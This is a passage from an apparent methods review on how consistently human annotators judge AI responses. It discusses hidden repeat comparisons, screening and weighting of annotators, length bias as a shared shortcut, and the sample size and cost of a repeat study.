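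Kiritchenko and Mohammad's 2017 study, which also examined repeated ratings, found that best-worst scaling gave more reliable scores than a rating scale for the sentiment of words and phrases. They measured reliability by comparing scores from two halves of the annotations, not by retesting annotators. There seems to be no controlled test of whether best-worst scaling makes annotators agree with themselves more often when they judge AI responses. Such a test would need its own chance baseline, because someone picking the best and worst of four responses at random would repeat both choices only 8% of the time.

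### Training

Training could help annotators apply the same standard from one day to the next. *DARC* (2026) describes a typical procedure for evaluating AI responses, with written criteria, example scores and practice. Its annotators also had to match the researchers' answers on a small set of test items, which for comparisons meant choosing the same response. The paper presents these steps as quality control and doesn't compare trained annotators with untrained ones.

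There appears to be no controlled test of whether training raises self-agreement on AI comparisons. In the lottery experiments, people became more consistent through practice alone, without making better choices, so improvement over time wouldn't be enough evidence that training works. A useful test would randomly assign annotators to training or to an equal amount of ordinary work, then have both groups repeat the same pairs.

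### Screening and weighting with hidden repeats

Developers can mix a few pairs that an annotator has already judged into their new work without marking them as repeats. They can then dismiss inconsistent annotators or give their answers less weight. Screening could raise the group's average self-agreement, but only if the repeated pairs correctly identify the less consistent annotators.

Twenty repeated comparisons per person are too few to identify unreliable annotators. If a developer dismissed anyone who repeated fewer than 14 of 20 choices, an annotator with a true self-agreement of 75% would fail 21% of the time, while one with 60% would pass 25% of the time. An annotator who was given harder pairs would also be more likely to fail.

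*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) used 20 hidden repeats to weight people's answers. Ten participants each looked at 1,800 scenes and selected which of five robot actions they would like, choosing 2.24 on average. A person's weight was the share of their yes-or-no decisions about the actions that stayed the same when a scene was repeated. The weights affected how much each person counted in the average score of an AI model that tried to predict their choices.

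This formula gives a lot of weight to people who guess. Someone who selected actions at random, but as often as the average participant, would repeat about 51% of the decisions and receive a weight of 0.51, just over half the weight of someone who was perfectly consistent. Correcting for chance would reduce the guesser's weight to about zero.

The weighting also made little difference. It raised the average of the ten participants' scores from 73.5 to 73.9 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 71.0 to 71.4 for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a reward model with these weights, so larger effects remain possible.

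Screening on other measures has not been shown to help either. Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether their filtering would improve a reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues saw no gain from excluding annotators who often disagreed with others.

### When consistency comes from a shared shortcut

The main objection to all these remedies is that a shared shortcut can also make people more consistent. Suppose two annotators each have a 70% chance of choosing the better response in any pair, and every judgment is independent. They agree on 58% of pairs, and each repeats 58% of their own choices when shown the same pairs again. If both instead always choose the longer response, and the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, agreement and self-agreement rise to 100% while accuracy falls to 60%.

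Yang and colleagues raise this concern about their own results, because the better legal documents were usually longer. To test it, they rewrote the lower-quality documents to reverse which one in each pair was longer, then had lawyers return for 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. If that share applied to the overall result of 66.9%, the lawyers would have preferred the better document only about 56% of the time without the effect of length. That is close to the 54.2% for criteria-based scores, although length may have influenced those scores too.

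The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. Length may also be part of quality in legal work, where covering exceptions takes space. The result therefore doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, but it shows how a quick and fairly consistent judgment could depend heavily on a simple cue.

To answer the objection, researchers can check judgments against something other than agreement. They can use outcomes, such as whether a program runs correctly, when those depend mostly on quality. Outcomes work less well in law, because a side with a good brief can lose when the facts are against it. Researchers can instead build a known difference into the responses, as Yang and colleagues did, or compare annotators' choices with expert judgments.

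Experts can also be wrong. Hui and Berberich found about 20 web pages where the crowdworkers' answers revealed apparent mistakes by the trained judges. For the query "view my internet history", for example, the judges had graded a page about the history of the internet as highly relevant. When agreement with experts drops, the disputed items are therefore worth checking.

Researchers can also make length a less useful shortcut for annotators by pairing reports of similar length. Liu and colleagues compared only reports whose lengths were within 10% of each other. Other shortcuts, such as favoring impressive-looking tables, could remain.

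### A minimal repeat study

A small study could measure self-agreement during ordinary annotation:

1. Keep a code for each annotator, and record every choice, its strength, the time and which response was on the left.
2. After about a week, draw a random sample of each annotator's earlier pairs, including close calls and ties.
3. Mix these pairs into new work without marking them, and hide the earlier choices.
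4. Reverse the left-right order of every repeated pair, and keep everything else the same, including the instructions.
5. Report how many choices stayed the same, how many reversed and how many changed to or from a tie, with separate figures for strong and slight preferences.

A week is a compromise, since the best interval is unknown. The record should also include how many other pairs the annotator judged in between.

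Reversing the order of every pair when it is repeated prevents a habit of clicking left from looking like consistency. Researchers who also want to measure that habit could keep the original order for a random half of the repeats, though they would need a larger sample.

To estimate a self-agreement rate p to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

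repeated pairs. If p is 75% and the margin is five percentage points, n is about 288. This treats the repeats as independent, but some annotators are probably more consistent than others. If each annotator repeats m pairs, and a share ρ of the variation in whether choices match comes from differences between annotators, the required number is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ at 0.1, an assumed value, the requirements are:

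| Repeats per annotator | Annotators needed | Total repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81 | 403 |
| 10 | 55 | 547 |
| 20 | 42 | 836 |
| 50 | 34 | 1,700 |

If the aim is to learn about annotators in general, asking many annotators to repeat a few pairs each is more efficient than asking a few annotators to repeat many. With only ten annotators, the margin of error would stay above eight points however many pairs they repeated. A company that wants to know only about its own ten annotators can measure their consistency precisely by having them repeat more pairs.

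### The cost of repeating pairs

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that repeat tests are too expensive for large projects, and reply that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. A repeated comparison takes about as long as a new one, and it doesn't require new responses. The table uses the 79 seconds that readers averaged per pair in Broukhim and colleagues' study, combined with the $14 an hour paid in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. For lawyers, it uses the median time and the two hourly values in *JudgmentBench*:

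| Annotators | Cost per pair | 288 repeats | 547 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers at $14 an hour | $0.31 | $88 | $168 |
| Lawyers at $125 an hour | $4 | $1,152 | $2,188 |
| Lawyers at $1,000 an hour | $32 | $9,216 | $17,504 |

These figures cover only annotation time, and the lawyers' costs would be higher if some comparisons took much longer than the median. The same money could instead pay for labels on the same number of new pairs, but 547 labels would add less than 1% to the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released.

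The same number of repeats adds proportionally more work to a small expert dataset. *JudgmentBench* contains 1,530 comparisons, so 547 repeats would increase the work by more than a third. A less precise study may make more sense for a dataset of this size. Having twenty lawyers repeat five pairs each would cost about $400 at $125 an hour and would estimate self-agreement to within about ten percentage points.
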